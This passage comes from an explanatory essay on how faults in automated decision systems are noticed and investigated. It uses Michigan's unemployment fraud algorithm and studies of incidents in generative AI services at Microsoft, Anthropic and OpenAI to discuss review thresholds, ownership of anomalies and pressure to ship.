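Another error arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging assigns about $460 to every week, so the person seems to have hidden wages while claiming. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of 6,872 reversals to this practice. Staff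 had played some part in all the reversed cases, so human involvement had not removed the mistake.

There were earlier warnings. The fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Catching more real fraud would also have increased the fund, but growth this large was a good reason to check some cases. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) noted that by the time of a state audit in April 2016, the station had been reporting for a year on innocent people accused of fraud.

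A random sample of 100 findings made by computer alone would have contained about 85 that the agency later reversed. Careful readers could have found the problem within days if they had questioned the averaging rule and asked for evidence of intent. Appeals were a weaker source of information because only about 7% of the fraud findings from the period were appealed.

The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015, but took two more years to finish reviewing the old ones. Rolling back a faulty model likewise prevents new mistakes but doesn't correct past decisions. To correct those, the developer needs records of whom they affected.

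### Who owns an anomaly

Rao and colleagues report the complaint in the NIST workshops that plans for handling anomalies were unclear, as well as calls for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. Without such thresholds, someone has to argue for each investigation while the evidence is still weak, as Anthropic's evidence was in early August 2025.

It is often unclear who should investigate, because one symptom can have many causes. Chen and colleagues found that strange output from Microsoft's generative AI services might come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse, and a different team may be responsible for each. Staff reassigned 14.3% of the incidents that people reported, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected. Incidents in generative AI services took 72% longer to bring under control than those in other services.

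During an emergency, engineers often restore the service before they repair the cause, which is sensible. In the study, bugs caused 21.5% of the serious generative AI incidents, but only 7.6% of the remedies were code changes. If nobody returns to the cause later, a temporary remedy can hide it, as Anthropic's workaround did for eight months.

Microsoft's figures also suggest that some faults are easier to notice than others. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 high-severity incidents and found that software had detected about 74% of them. Many were failures such as timeouts, which software can easily count. Fluent but wrong answers are much harder to detect automatically, so the result does not show that monitors would catch most systematic errors.

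Pressure to ship makes delay more likely. Participants in the NIST workshops described a "move fast and break things" attitude even in high-consequence fields, and OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Anthropic, while moving very fast, failed to notice an irritating fault on Claude's website that affected paying customers. After a rise in outages caused by AI agents, Amazon's retail organisation began requiring senior approval for junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. This makes someone clearly responsible but gives senior engineers more to review.

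Even an anomaly assigned to someone may stay unresolved for a long time. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve, because engineers often left them open. A fault confined to a small slice of traffic can look minor if the developer measures severity by its effect on all traffic. Also ranking faults by the harm to each affected person would make such a fault more likely to get an engineer's attention.
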